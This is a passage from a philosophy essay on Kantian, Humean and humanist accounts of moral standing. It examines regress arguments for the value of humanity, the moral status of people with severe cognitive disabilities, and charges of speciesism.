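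To support the first premise, Walden defines "things" as whatever is valuable only because of its relation to persons, and argues that nothing can be worth more than what gives it its value. A muffin, for example, can't be worth more than the pleasure and nourishment it provides. But pleasure and nourishment are what is good about the muffin, while the person who eats it is the one *for whom* it is good. Someone could accept that muffins would be worthless without people to enjoy them and still deny that this tells us anything about the worth of people. If each person had infinite value, it would also be hard to explain why we should save five people rather than one, since five times an infinite amount is no more than that amount.

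### Does choosing an end presuppose the worth of the chooser?

In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard (2021) restates an argument she first published in 1986 and that Wood has defended in a similar form. Philosophers call it the regress argument because it starts with something we value, such as learning the violin, and works back to the condition of its value.

1. I can't rationally decide to do this unless I take it to be good.
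2. Playing the violin isn't good in itself. It is just something I want to do.
3. So if it is good, this must be because I have rationally chosen it.
4. So in choosing it, I treat my own capacity for rational choice as able to make things good.
5. So I must value that capacity, which is my humanity.

Many readers have objected to the last step, which assumes that whatever makes other things valuable must be valuable itself. A parliament can make an act illegal without being illegal itself, and a chooser might likewise make things good without having any value. Korsgaard now answers that we value different kinds of things in different ways, and that to value a person is to treat what that person wants or chooses as mattering. If my wanting to play the violin is enough to make me spend years practising, I already treat myself as someone whose wishes matter. Her argument therefore doesn't need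 the general principle that the critics reject.

This is a good answer, but it leaves the earlier steps open to doubt. A dog eats its dinner without taking dinner to be good. Hume might say that we often do the same, and that a hungry man can eat without first crediting himself with the power to make food valuable. Korsgaard can reply that human beings, unlike dogs, can ask whether a desire is worth acting on, and that someone who goes ahead has in effect answered yes. That is plausible for a person who gives ten years to the violin. But he may well think that he chose music because it is worth ten years of anyone's life. He would then reject the second step, and for him the regress would end with music rather than with himself.

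Bader also doubts that Kant could have meant this argument, because on Kant's own views the regress would not end in humanity. Kant holds that useful things are good because of the happiness they bring, and that happiness is good only on the condition of a good will. Neither happiness nor a good will is the same as humanity, which even rational beings without a good will have. This counts against the regress as a reading of Kant, although someone who disagreed with him about happiness could still use the argument.

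### Is rational nature simply valuable?

A realist about value does not need the regress argument. On the realist account, we ought to respect rational nature because it has objective value, whatever our choices may presuppose. Kant's phrase "absolute worth" suggests this view. The view also makes it easy to explain why other people matter, since rational nature would be just as valuable in you as in me.

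In a review of the essay collection *Rethinking the Value of Humanity*, MacLean (2025) asks why rationality should be the basis of moral value "rather than the ability to fly". According to MacLean, the book's essays on Kant share the interpretation that he thought things are valuable because we value them, and did not think of value as a property that we first discover in rational beings and then respond to.

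The realist can answer that explanations must stop somewhere, and that we can't explain why pain is bad either. But anyone who has burnt a hand knows that pain is bad, while people who have reasoned all their lives still disagree about whether the ability to reason makes a being matter more than a dog. Kant would also have reason to dislike this answer because, like Clarke's position, it relies on a moral truth that we are simply supposed to see, and he wanted to show that the moral law comes from our own will.

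The realist account also leads to trade-offs. If humanity is valuable, it seems that we should protect as much of it as we can. Suppose that by lying to one person I could prevent five other people from telling equally serious lies. Lying would then reduce the number of people treated merely as a means. Bader quotes the philosopher Robert Nozick, who remarked that on such a view Kant should have told us to *minimise* the use of humanity merely as a means. Kant instead tells each of us not to use anyone in this way.

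A realist might say that some values call for respect rather than promotion, just as someone who values friendship doesn't betray one friend to make two more. Bader replies that a single value can't call for both, but Kant's formula requires both, since it forbids deceiving people and tells us to further their ends. Bader's reason is that we respect things that already exist and promote states of affairs that don't exist yet. That doesn't seem to settle the matter. If I value my friend, I won't read her letters, and I will help her find a job. I respect *her* and promote her *success*, but I do both because she matters to me.

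### Respect without a prior value

Oliver Sensen reverses the order of explanation by putting the moral law first. On his account, the law directly requires us to respect rational beings, and no prior value of theirs explains this requirement. Bader quotes him as writing that dignity "is not itself a concept that carries any justificatory weight". Sensen's view fits Kant's claim in the *Critique of Practical Reason* that the moral law determines what is morally good, not the other way round. Because Sensen doesn't base respect on the value of rationality, he doesn't have to explain why rationality is more valuable than the ability to fly.

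Kant has to explain why the law requires respect for rational beings in particular. One possible answer comes from the test of universal law, which requires me to imagine other people acting on my maxim too, sometimes at my expense. Kant's prosperous man, for example, has to imagine needing help himself. So those who live by the law also benefit when others do, and this would be true even if nobody had any special value.

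But this protects others only because I could be in their place. Suppose I adopt the maxim of taking whatever I like from beings too weak to resist me. If I am stronger than everyone else and always will be, I can will that everyone act on this maxim, because nobody will ever be able to take anything from me. Hume's weak rational creatures had no rights because they could do nothing to us, and if Sensen's account contains nothing more, they would be no better off under Kant's law.

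Bader thinks that dignity fills this gap. On this view, dignity is a status rather than a kind of value, and every being with humanity has it. Before I can ask whether everyone could act on my maxim, I need to know who "everyone" is, and Bader thinks it includes every being with this status. If so, I can't leave out the weak creatures. They are rational, so I have to ask whether my maxim could be a law for them too, and not only for those as strong as I am.

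This brings us closer to the kingdom of ends, where the weak creatures make the laws along with everyone else. It would be odd for them to make a law that let others rob them at will. But the strong being may still ask why it should regard the creatures as fellow lawmakers when it could take their things.

### From my humanity to yours

The regress argument faces a similar difficulty. Even if it shows that I must value my own humanity, I may not have to value yours. Kant says that you regard yourself as an end on the same ground that I regard myself as one, so it seems inconsistent of me to count only myself. But consistency doesn't require me to count you too. In chess, I can accept that you have the same reason to protect your king as I have to protect mine, and still attack yours without contradicting myself.

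Korsgaard argued against other Kantians in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that consistency could make me admit only that your humanity matters to *you* as mine matters to me. As Ben-Moshe (2023) explains in *An Adam Smithian Account of Humanity*, she tried to show that yours must also matter to *me* by arguing that reasons are public by nature. She drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a language that only he could understand. A word has a meaning only if there is a difference between using it correctly and incorrectly, and she thought this required at least two people, one to lay down the rule and one to follow it. She held that the same is true of reasons, so your reasons have force for me too.

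According to Ben-Moshe, the usual criticism is that the argument may refute someone who thinks that whatever seems to him to be a reason is one, but not an egoist who thinks that he has reason to do only what is in his own interest. The egoist can admit that he sometimes mistakes his interest and that other people can correct him. A bystander can tell me that I have made a bad move in chess without giving me a reason to help my opponent.

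In 2021 Korsgaard gave a different answer, based on a distinction between valuing a property and having a standing. If I value my intelligence, I might try to preserve and improve it without caring about yours. Citizenship is a standing. If I say that I may vote here because I am a citizen, I can't deny that you may vote here too if you are a citizen. Korsgaard thinks humanity is like citizenship. When I choose an end, I act as though I had the right to decide that it is worth pursuing, and I have this right only because I am a rational being. So every other rational being has it too. She compares forcing someone to do something to taking away their vote, and deceiving them to tampering with their ballot.

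Kant's duties to oneself are harder to explain on this reading. If humanity gives a woman the standing to decide what is worthwhile, she could apparently decide to end her own life. Korsgaard doesn't defend Kant's ban on suicide, but she thinks she can explain his other duties to oneself. On her view, we should value our role as lawmakers and so develop our talents, just as voters should inform themselves and not go "drunk to the polls".

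The comparison with citizenship is an improvement, because someone who claims a right must be able to say what entitles him to it. If a thief tells me he took my bicycle because he wanted it, I think he had no right to take it, and I don't just regret that he was quicker than I was. If I have a claim on him only because I am a person with plans of my own, he has the same claim on me, and I can't take his bicycle just because I want it.

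But not everyone has to make such claims. The egoist dislikes being cheated but doesn't think he has been wronged. Citizens can vote because their country's rules give them votes, but the egoist doesn't believe there is a kingdom of ends that gives his choices a similar standing. He sees a choice as more like a chess move than a vote, and Korsgaard hasn't shown that he is mistaken.

### The alternative from Adam Smith

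Ben-Moshe tries to use sympathy to make the step from my humanity to yours, drawing on Adam Smith (1723–1790), a Scottish philosopher and economist who was a friend of Hume's. In Hume's theory, sympathy starts with a belief about what another person feels. In Smith's, we imagine ourselves in the other person's situation, either as ourselves or as that person. If my friend is afraid of flying and I am not, I can imagine myself on her flight and feel little. Or I can imagine being *her* on that flight, and then I feel some of her fear.

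Smith thought that we want other people to sympathise with us and want to deserve their approval. We learn to see ourselves as they see us. When we notice that some of them are biased or misinformed, we begin to imagine how we would look to an *impartial spectator*, who knows the facts and has no stake in them. To this spectator, I am only one person among many and no better than the rest. Ben-Moshe grants that this alone would show only that your point of view matters to you as mine does to me. But the impartial spectator also favours sympathy that is free of self-love, and so requires me to imagine being you. When I do, I have to take your reasons into account, though I don't have to agree with them. For example, I should try to understand how things look to a cruel man, but the impartial spectator won't approve of what the man wants.

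This is a more believable account of how most of us come to take other people seriously. Few people do so because they noticed that it would be inconsistent not to. But the account depends on a capacity and a desire for sympathy, as Ben-Moshe acknowledges. Ben-Moshe mentions a highly narcissistic person who has his own point of view but can't enter into anyone else's. The argument gives that person no reason to care about us. Our visitor is in a similar position, since it doesn't want anyone's sympathy. We could still try to see things from its point of view, if it has reasons for what it does, but nothing in Smith's account would require it to do the same for us.

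So the argument from sympathy works only for beings who are like us in certain ways, which was Hume's original difficulty. Kant wanted an argument that would work for every rational being.

### Would a clever agent contradict itself?

The visitor keeps its promises and complains when we break ours. It feels no affection or concern for anyone, but this doesn't make it inconsistent. Kant's law requires it to respect us and help us pursue our ends, and it can do both without warmth. It would be inconsistent only if it complained that we had no right to lie to it and then lied to us whenever that was convenient.

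We can imagine a different agent that also lacks fellow feeling and is extremely clever. It plans years ahead and deceives people whenever it gains from it. When others deceive it, it changes its plans and never complains that they have wronged it. This agent doesn't seem to contradict itself. It knows that we have aims, just as it does, and uses this knowledge to predict what we will do. It has never claimed that its aims give anyone else a reason to act, so it can consistently deny that ours give it one.

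Kant thinks an agent can reason without error and still use reason only to serve other motives. In *Religion within the Limits of Reason Alone* (1793), he distinguishes three "predispositions" in human nature. *Animality* includes the drives to preserve ourselves, to have and raise children, and to live with others, none of which requires reason. *Humanity* requires reason, but only to serve other motives, as when we judge how happy we are by comparing ourselves with our neighbours. *Personality* is the capacity to recognise the moral law and to act from respect for it. Only personality depends on reason that is "practical of itself", meaning it can move us to act without serving some other desire.

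Kant adds in a note that we can't infer personality from humanity. The most rational being in the world might work out perfectly which of its desires to satisfy, and how, without ever suspecting that there was a moral law. If the law were not already in us, no amount of clever reasoning would lead us to it. Our clever agent may be such a being. If so, it lacks an awareness of the moral law that reasoning about how to satisfy its desires could never supply, but it hasn't contradicted itself or reasoned badly.

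In the *Groundwork*, Kant says that what has dignity is morality, and humanity "insofar as it is capable of morality". People often summarise him, mistakenly, as saying that we must respect others because they are intelligent or can make plans. He puts skill among the things that have only a price, so a clever agent with no capacity for morality would have no dignity. A man who is bad at arithmetic and at managing money, but who understands that he mustn't cheat, has the same dignity as a genius.

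Kant grounds dignity in the capacity for rational agency, however well or badly someone uses it. Korsgaard notes that Kant sometimes seems to say that only those who *act* morally are ends in themselves. She thinks he means that we live up to our own worth only by acting well. It doesn't follow that we may use bad people merely as means, and Kant also thinks that we can never be certain of anyone's deepest motives. A murderer still has dignity because he understands, or at least could understand, that murder is wrong.

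This leaves a tension in Kant's view. The formula of humanity protects the capacity to set oneself ends, which the clever agent has. The regress argument also starts from choosing ends, so if it worked, it would seem to give the agent as much worth as anyone. Kant may not have noticed the problem because he believed that human beings always have both this capacity and the capacity to recognise the moral law. He says we can misuse our animality and our humanity but can't root out any of the three predispositions. So among human beings, as he saw them, it makes no difference whether we respect those who can set ends or those who can recognise the moral law.

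Whether moral standing depends on the capacity to set ends or the capacity for morality could make a great difference for rational beings other than humans. If only the capacity to set ends matters, we can wrong a clever agent by deceiving it, even if it doesn't understand that it wrongs us when it deceives us. If the capacity for morality matters, as Kant says in the passage on dignity, such an agent has no share in making the laws of the kingdom of ends and no claim to their protection. The second view fits better with Kant's reason for thinking that rational beings have dignity, which is that they give themselves the law they obey. But it raises a difficulty, because some human beings can't recognise a moral law either.

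## The view that being human itself counts

Kant's claim that dignity belongs to beings capable of morality seems to leave out some human beings. Suppose Ruth has had a severe brain disorder since birth. She has never learned to speak or plan, and she has no idea that some actions are wrong. She likes warmth and music, and she cries when something hurts. As far as anyone can tell, her mental abilities are about the same as those of her family's dog. Yet nearly everyone thinks we owe Ruth much more than we owe the dog, and that it would be terribly wrong to kill her and use her organs to save several people.

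Some philosophers explain this by saying that Ruth is human, and that being human matters morally in itself. Bernard Williams and Kieran Setiya call this view *humanism*. Humanists don't treat being human as a rough sign of something else that matters, such as the ability to reason or feel. Ruth can't reason about what to do, and the dog feels as much as she does, so neither ability explains why we treat the two so differently.

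The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* uses the term "radical cognitive disability" for conditions like Ruth's. These conditions limit or prevent the abilities that many philosophers think give a being full moral standing, such as awareness of oneself over time, acting on reasons and responding to moral demands. People with mild or moderate disabilities have these abilities. The philosopher Eva Kittay doubts that we can be certain that anyone lacks them. McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, replies that some infants are born without the parts of the brain needed for consciousness, and that it would be surprising if no human brain developed to a point between theirs and ours. McMahan is probably right, but it is still very hard to know who has such a disability, since tests can easily miss understanding in someone who doesn't speak.

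### Kantian answers

On Kant's view, a man who is asleep still has dignity, even though he can't recognise a moral law at the time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Kant's moral philosophy, dignity depends on having the capacity for morality, whether or not someone is using it or has developed it. A sleeping person keeps that capacity, just as a sleeping pianist keeps the ability to play, and so does someone in a coma. Kant thought that babies have a moral nature which has yet to develop. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he says that parents bring a *person* into the world without its consent, and so owe it to the child to make it content with its condition as far as they can.

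Babies are a harder case than sleepers because they have never reasoned about anything. Someone might object that a baby is only a potential moral agent, and that being a potential surgeon doesn't entitle a medical student to operate. Kant has to reply that a baby already has a rational nature, though it can't reason yet. Even if this works for babies, it doesn't seem to help Ruth, who will never develop as they do.

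Some Kantians, including Wood, accept that people like Ruth lack the basic standing that the rest of us have. On this view, we have duties *regarding* her but none *to* her. They say we should treat her humanely because this makes us treat other people better, or as a kindness to her family. These are real reasons, but the main reason is that mistreating Ruth wrongs her. A nurse who torments her wrongs her just as much even if she has no family and he will never deal with anyone else again.

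Korsgaard has suggested a more practical safeguard. Since we can easily be mistaken about people's capacities, and such mistakes could be dreadful, we should assume that every human being has full standing unless we have very strong evidence to the contrary. This is good advice and would protect almost everyone, but it protects Ruth only because we may have misjudged her. Similarly, a hunter holds his fire because the thing moving in the bushes may be a person. If it was only the wind, he would have wronged nobody by shooting. We don't think that being right about Ruth's capacities would make it permissible to experiment on her.

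Patrick Kain argues that Kant never excluded people like Ruth. Kant says in several places that all human beings have dignity, and Kain thinks Kant's theories of biology and psychology explain why. According to those theories, every human being has what moral personhood requires, even if it never shows. Other scholars disagree. Susan Shell, for example, suggests in an essay in *Human Dignity and Bioethics*, a volume from the President's Council on Bioethics, that for Kant human beings acquire moral standing as they acquire the faculty of moral reasoning. There is little or no evidence that Kant thought about severe cognitive disability, so it is hard to say what he would have concluded.

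Even if Kain is right about what Kant meant, his reading is difficult to use as a defence of Ruth's standing, because it credits her with a capacity for morality that her brain could never allow her to use. McMahan asks people who think that only humans have souls how they can tell that animals lack them, and we can ask the same question about this capacity. If nothing about Ruth's brain or behaviour counts against her having a hidden capacity for morality, it's unclear why anything about the dog's brain or behaviour should count against the dog having one.

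Other philosophers appeal to the kind of being Ruth is, without claiming that she has the capacity herself. John Finnis holds that a person is anything that belongs to a kind with a rational nature. McMahan replies with an example based on the doctrine of original sin, in which human beings are sinful by nature and deserve to go to hell, but God has created one woman without sin. A just God wouldn't send her to hell merely because sinfulness is normal for her kind. McMahan suggests that we accept the argument from kinds when it raises someone's standing, but would reject it if it lowered their standing. The argument from kinds also differs from humanism, because it makes being human matter only through its usual connection with reason.

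A last group of Kantians bases respect on something else. In her more recent work, Korsgaard argues that valuing anything commits us to valuing all animals, human or not, as ends. Sensen holds that respect for all human beings, whatever they are like, is part of being a rational agent. Korsgaard's argument covers Ruth, but it covers the dog in the same way, so it doesn't yet explain why we owe Ruth more. Sensen's view singles out human beings, but if nothing about them calls for respect, it is hard to see why reason should require us to respect all of them and no dogs.

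### The Humean answer

Hume can easily include Ruth in the moral community, since we sympathise with her when she cries. Most of us feel more for her than for the dog because she is more like us.

Hume also thinks we can pity people for losses they don't feel. In the *Treatise*, he says we blush for people who make fools of themselves without noticing. He thinks we find a murder worse if the victim was asleep and felt safe, and that we pity a captive infant prince more because he doesn't understand what has happened to him. In these cases, the imagination supplies the feeling that usually goes with such a situation. So a Humean can explain why people feel sad that Ruth will never have a conversation, even though she doesn't miss it.

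Feeling is an unreliable basis for moral claims. McMahan notes that until fairly recently, societies hid people with severe cognitive disabilities in dismal institutions and mostly forgot about them. If these people's claims had depended on how others felt about them, their claims would have been weaker then than they are now. That can't be right; the neglect was wrong because they had a claim to better treatment.

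Hume could answer that people in those days failed to take up the general point of view, and that they would have felt more if they had thought about life inside the institutions. This answer explains why the neglect was a mistake, but it creates a problem about the dog. If the general point of view also corrects for how much a creature resembles us, then Ruth and the dog deserve equal concern whenever they suffer equally. If it doesn't, Ruth's protection depends on how much she seems like us, and people who find her strange or frightening will think they owe her less.

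### Diamond on having a human life to lead

Cora Diamond's *The Importance of Being Human*, which has the same title as McNaughton's reply to it, opens with an argument that she rejects. According to this argument, the properties that make us members of a biological species have no moral relevance. Reason and self-consciousness may be morally relevant, but if so, they matter in any creature that has them. In ethics we should therefore stop talking about human beings and talk instead about "persons", meaning whatever has the properties that matter.

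Diamond thinks this argument overlooks what we ordinarily mean by a human being. She describes a human being as someone who has "a human life to lead", rather than by biological classification or a list of abilities. Diamond (1991) opens *Response to McNaughton* by recalling that this phrase puzzled John Marshall, a philosopher with Kantian views. Marshall took leading a human life to involve having ideas about how to live and acting on them, which Ruth can't do. Diamond answers that a person may live her whole life without reason, and that this is then what her one human life has been, a human fate even if we may think it a terrible one.

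Diamond says that a sense of sharing a mysterious origin and an uncertain fate binds us to one another, including the dead, the unborn and people who can't speak. She is describing a way of seeing people, which she calls imaginative, rather than offering proof that we have duties to them. In her example, someone is touched by the way a severely disabled person responds to music. Ruth's sister might be touched like this when Ruth goes quiet at the sound of a piano. She sees Ruth as someone who, like her, has been born into the world and has only one life in it, rather than assessing Ruth's musical ability.

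In an earlier paper, Diamond argued that having duties to human beings is part of how we learn what a human being is, not a conclusion we draw after finding that out. We learn the difference between people and animals by sitting down to meals at which, as she puts it, "We are around the table and they are on it." We also give babies names, hold funerals for them if they die, and don't eat our dead.

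McMahan objects that Diamond never says what "human" means if it doesn't refer to biology. His dog, like a human being without reason, will die, so he asks why the dog doesn't have a human fate. He argues that being moved by a response to music doesn't distinguish human beings from dogs, because a dog's response might move us too. Stephen Mulhall, who defends a view similar to Diamond's, says that human beings share a common life. McMahan replies that the philosopher George Pitcher had two dogs who were like children to him and his partner and were well known to their friends. He argues that these dogs took part in human life more fully than some human beings can.

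McMahan also doubts that our practices can settle the question. Many earlier societies saw no more reason to respect the corpses of foreigners than those of animals. They may have learnt this attitude at home, as we learnt our own customs, but it was still a prejudice. Even if we have inherited a concept of human beings that excludes animals, we can criticise it and form a better one.

The demand for a definition is less damaging than the objection about practices. We can recognise friendship without being able to define it exactly, and Diamond has described something that many people who care for someone like Ruth would recognise. But she has said little to a person who looks at Ruth and doesn't see her in this way. We want to tell him that he is missing something about *Ruth*, not only that he sees her differently from the rest of us.

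### McNaughton's reply

Diamond told McNaughton in a letter that we can reflect critically on how we treat other human beings, but not by asking whether they merit that treatment. But in *The Importance of Being Human*, McNaughton argues that our responses must fit what their objects merit, and compares people like Ruth with pets.

A family may name a rabbit, let it live in the house and be horrified at the idea of eating it, while an identical rabbit on a farm is eaten. The first rabbit did nothing to earn its better treatment. It is a pet because the family treats it as one, so it would be circular to justify the treatment by saying that it is a pet. If being one of us were like being a pet, Ruth would be one of us only because we treat her that way. A society that shut her away would be making no more of a mistake than a family that decides not to keep a rabbit. Diamond told McNaughton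 that she hadn't meant to argue like this, but the example still shows what we don't want to say about Ruth.

McNaughton takes what he thinks is a better answer from one of Diamond's own footnotes. Ruth has been deprived of a normal human life, while the dog, which has similar abilities, is living a normal dog's life. This difference justifies a response to Ruth that the dog doesn't call for. It also makes her humanity relevant, since we couldn't describe what she has lost without mentioning it. McNaughton calls such things facts, though not biological ones. He says that science isn't the only source of facts, and he distrusts Diamond's contrast between what we observe and what we imagine.

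McNaughton thinks being human can matter in different ways in different cases. He is a *particularist*, someone who thinks a feature can be a reason in one case and not in another. For example, the fact that a remark would make people laugh is usually a reason to make it, but not at a funeral. Similarly, the thought about deprivation doesn't apply to healthy newborn babies, who haven't lost anything. In their case, it may matter that they will have a human life to lead if we look after them. The usual objection to counting potential is that we don't treat potential surgeons as surgeons. A particularist replies that potential can count for nothing when we decide who may operate and still count for a great deal when we decide how to treat a baby.

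This lets McNaughton say sensible things about different cases, but it also makes his view hard to test. Someone who treats potential as important in babies but not in medical students should explain the difference. One plausible answer is that killing a baby takes away its whole future, while refusing to let a student operate only makes her wait. But killing a puppy takes away its future too, so we would still need to explain why a *human* future matters more.

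The philosopher David Cockburn raised a different objection to the thought about deprivation at the conference where McNaughton gave his paper. If Ruth has missed out on a normal life, we may want to make it up to her with whatever comforts she can enjoy, but it is less clear why this should stop us from experimenting on her painlessly or making fun of her when she can't notice. McNaughton tentatively answers that when someone has already lost so much, we should be unwilling to do anything that might make her life worse. He admits that this would still permit experiments that couldn't possibly harm her, and asks whether these would be wrong. Many people would say that they would be, and that mocking her is wrong too.

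It is also doubtful whether someone like Ruth has been deprived of anything. In *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice*, McMahan (1996) had already questioned whether the usual arguments for compensating people for natural disadvantages apply to those who have had severe cognitive disabilities from birth. In his view, we should judge how well off an individual is by what was possible for that individual, not by what is normal for the species. We don't pity a dog for being unable to read, and McMahan sees no reason to think Ruth is worse off than a dog with the same abilities.

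This seems too quick. A bird that hatches without wings has something wrong with it, while a mouse without wings doesn't, and we need to know what kind of animal each is to see this. But McMahan can accept that something is wrong with the bird and still deny that this is bad *for* the bird if it is warm, well fed and content.

McNaughton's argument faces a problem even if he is right that disability can be a deprivation. Suppose Ruth's disorder is genetic, so she could never have had an ordinary mind. Tom has the same abilities, but only because he lacked oxygen at birth. Tom has clearly lost something, while it is at least debatable whether Ruth has. Yet hardly anyone thinks we may do things to Ruth that we may not do to Tom. So deprivation doesn't explain why we mustn't use people, though it may explain why we grieve for them.

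### Williams and the alien rulers

Bernard Williams defended humanism in his lecture "The Human Prejudice". According to a summary in the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, he says that philosophers who compare humanism with racism have a "deep misconception" and are trying to project human attitudes onto the universe.

*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016) explains what Williams meant. People used to believe that human beings were important to the universe, perhaps because God took a special interest in them. Williams thinks this is an illusion, because the universe has no point of view from which anything could be important or unimportant. But we don't need such a point of view to put human beings first. They matter more *to us*, which is hardly surprising, and he thinks this is all we express when we put them first.

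Williams then asks his opponents why they think reason or self-consciousness matters. If they answer that we value these things, he can reply that we value human beings too. If they answer that the world is simply better with rational creatures in it, they are again imagining that the universe is on our side.

This argument works better against reason than against feeling. Someone can think pain is bad without thinking it matters to the universe. Pain is bad for whoever feels it, whether that is the dog or Ruth. Williams tries to answer this by imagining an impartial observer who takes on all the suffering in the world. He thinks this observer would find it unendurable and want to annihilate the planet. Singer replies that an impartial observer would take account of happiness as well. Grau answers that no sane person who really felt all that suffering would find the happiness much consolation.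 But we don't have to feel everyone's suffering to weigh it equally. A hospital manager, for example, can give equal weight to a thousand patients without sharing their pain.

In Williams's best-known example, benevolent aliens who know much more than we do come to rule the Earth. They conclude that the world would go better if they painlessly removed our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. In another version, they conclude that it would go better without us. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) quotes the only question Williams thinks would then remain: "Which side are you on?" He compares people who resist the aliens out of loyalty to their species to a group defending its culture against outsiders who want to absorb it. Williams thinks this loyalty is an ethical idea we already have, and that we rely on it whenever we give someone special consideration for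 being human.

Singer replied that he would be on the side that does what is right. He thinks it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would find no alternative to removing us, but says that if one did, we should overcome our tribal instincts and accept the verdict. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu suggested that we could resist out of self-interest. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams wanted to know whether people like Singer and Savulescu could justify resistance *morally*.

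They would have done better to answer that the aliens, like the space travellers in Ridge's story, would be overruling rational beings about how to live. We object to this whatever the victims' species, so the objection doesn't depend on loyalty to our own.

Ruth makes a better example for Williams. Suppose the aliens respect rational beings but want to take Ruth and a few hundred people like her for medical experiments. The objection about overruling rational beings no longer applies, because Ruth doesn't direct her own life. Most of us would still refuse to hand them over, and more firmly than if the aliens had asked for the same number of dogs. It seems most people would say "She's one of us" without first needing to learn what she could do.

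### From loyalty to rights

Loyalty can explain why we put Ruth first, but it doesn't obviously give her rights. Setiya (2018) defends a stronger view in *Humanism*. He argues that being human is relevant to ethics, that we have reason to care about human beings which we don't have to care about other animals, and that human beings have rights against us which other animals lack. He also holds that people with severe cognitive disabilities from birth are equal in worth to everyone else.

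The claim about rights needs more support than the claim about caring. A mother has reason to care more about her own son than about the boy next door, but both boys have an equal right not to be killed by her. So even if humanity were like a large family, it wouldn't follow that outsiders have fewer rights. Citizens can vote where foreigners can't, but we can explain that difference by the fact that people should have a vote in the country whose laws they live under. The right not to be used in painful experiments seems to depend much more on what the experiments would do to you than on which group you belong to.

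A humanist might reply that killing Ruth for her organs would be wrong even if it were painless and she had no idea of the future, so her interests can't fully explain why it is wrong. This is a fair point against anyone who shares that conviction, but it shows only that we believe something like Setiya's view, not that we are right to believe it.

### The charge of speciesism

According to *Science and Speciesism*, the word "speciesism" dates from the 1970s, and Singer made it popular. He defined it as a bias in favour of the interests of one's own species and against those of others. He argues that comparable interests deserve equal consideration, so if an injection would hurt Ruth and the dog equally, their pain counts equally. Creatures can still have different interests. A normal adult who makes plans for years ahead has an interest in staying alive that a dog may not have. Ruth, like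 the dog, doesn't make such plans.

McMahan makes the charge differently. He follows James Rachels in holding *moral individualism*, the view that how we may treat individuals depends on their own characteristics and not on the groups they belong to. McMahan makes an exception for special relationships. If a child is mine, that can give me a reason to help her that a stranger doesn't have. But he thinks belonging to the same species is less like belonging to the same family, which most of us think matters, than like belonging to the same race, which we think shouldn't. It isn't a close or personal relationship, and it doesn't involve shared values, since Ruth can't share ours. He adds that partiality to our species does far more harm to animals than it does good to people like Ruth.

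Grau replies that humanists aren't talking about species in the biologist's sense. Savulescu had imagined discovering that half the people we know are made of silicon instead of carbon. He thought we wouldn't much care, and that species therefore doesn't matter to us. Grau concludes instead that we would still regard these people as human beings, because our ordinary concept of a human being has never depended on chemistry or genes. Grau seems right about the concept, but this only answers the complaint that humanists care about DNA. McMahan can still ask why Ruth falls under the concept and a much-loved dog doesn't.

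In reply to the comparison with racism, Williams argues that racists usually try to justify themselves with false claims that other races are less intelligent or less moral, while humanists don't normally offer any such excuse. He also notes that oppressed groups can speak up for themselves and demand their freedom, while animals never will. However, a racist who offered no excuses would be no better than one who did. And if anything, we should be more careful in how we treat animals because they can't speak for themselves, as in Ruth's case.

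The best reply is that being human might be *enough* for full protection without being *necessary* for it. Racists take away a standing people already have, whereas a humanist who protects Ruth takes nothing away from the dog. We could treat every human being as Ruth's family treats her, and also stop hurting animals for trivial reasons. Diamond, Williams and Grau all want people to show more concern for animals. The reply also deals with McMahan's point about harm, because our indifference to animals harms them, and our concern for people with disabilities does not.

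McMahan will say that we still need a reason to give Ruth more than the dog. The humanist can reply that she is one of us, and that he doesn't need to show that she is cleverer than the dog, just as her parents don't. We have no personal relationship with most human beings, but a man who has just learnt that he has a daughter in another city already has some responsibility for her, although their only connection so far is biological. So we can't dismiss a relationship just because it is biological. The humanist has answered the charge of prejudice, but he hasn't shown that being human does matter, and someone who feels no tie to human beings as such may be unmoved by his argument.

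McMahan also asks what humanism would mean for moral beings who aren't human. If Ruth matters because she is one of us, moral agents from Mars, who don't share her species, would have no more reason to protect her than to protect someone's pet. They would spare her only to avoid upsetting her family. Most of us would say that the Martians would wrong Ruth herself by harming her.

### A form of Hume's view, or a rival?

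The humanist can reply to this last objection with Hume's theory, which lets us judge beings that don't share our sentiments. A Martian who experiments on Ruth is cruel by our standards, whether or not he disapproves of cruelty. He may have no reason of his own to stop, but we can still say that he is wronging her.

In this respect, humanism looks like a form of Hume's view. Williams thinks that our ethics comes from us and that we have no higher authority to appeal to, and Hume reached a similar conclusion about God. The two men differ about reasons for action. Grau points out that for Williams, our reasons for acting depend on our loyalties, projects and habits of judgment as well as our present desires, and that we can change all of these through reflection and imagination. Diamond also starts from human responses, though she says more about imagination than about feeling.

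However, humanism is a rival to Hume's view of whom morality protects. Hume denied that we love mankind merely as such, while humanists hold that being human matters in itself. Setiya holds that it matters equally for everyone, which is closer to Kant. Hume's letter to Hutcheson doesn't support humanists either, since someone could agree that only human beings share our moral judgments and still think that Ruth and the dog have equal claims on us.

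The disagreement is sharpest over an infant born without the parts of the brain needed for consciousness. Such an infant will never feel anything, so it has no pain or pleasure for us to sympathise with. A follower of Hume can sympathise with the parents, or imagine what the child might have felt if it had been healthy. A humanist will say that we give the child a name, and a funeral when it dies, because it is one of us.

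## Whether moral judgment needs human feeling

Ruth needs protection, but nobody expects her to judge anyone. The visitor from another planet does seem to judge us, since it can say that we broke a promise and shouldn't have. The visitor belongs to the moral community if reason is enough for moral judgment, but not if moral judgment needs sentiments like ours, however well it reasons.

Hume and Kant both give feeling and reason substantial roles in morality, though Hume is usually associated with feeling and Kant with reason. It isn't obvious what moral judgment would need feeling for. Suppose a juror decides that a landlord treated his tenant cruelly. She might need feeling to reach this verdict, to understand "cruelly" as more than a word other people use, or to care enough to act on the verdict. Hume thinks we need feeling for all three. Kant thinks human beings need it to feel bound by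 duty, and that reason itself produces this feeling.

### How much Hume leaves to reason

In the *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume gives examples of reasoning that reverses a moral verdict. We naturally praise people who give money to beggars, because they seem to relieve distress, but when we notice that such gifts encourage idleness, we see them as a weakness. The ancients admired men who assassinated tyrants, but we have since learnt from history that assassinations make princes more suspicious and cruel, so we no longer treat these men as models. In both cases our concern for human happiness stays the same, and we change our minds because we have learnt more about what makes people happy. Questions of justice take even more reasoning, since the useful effects of a law may be obscure or may conflict.

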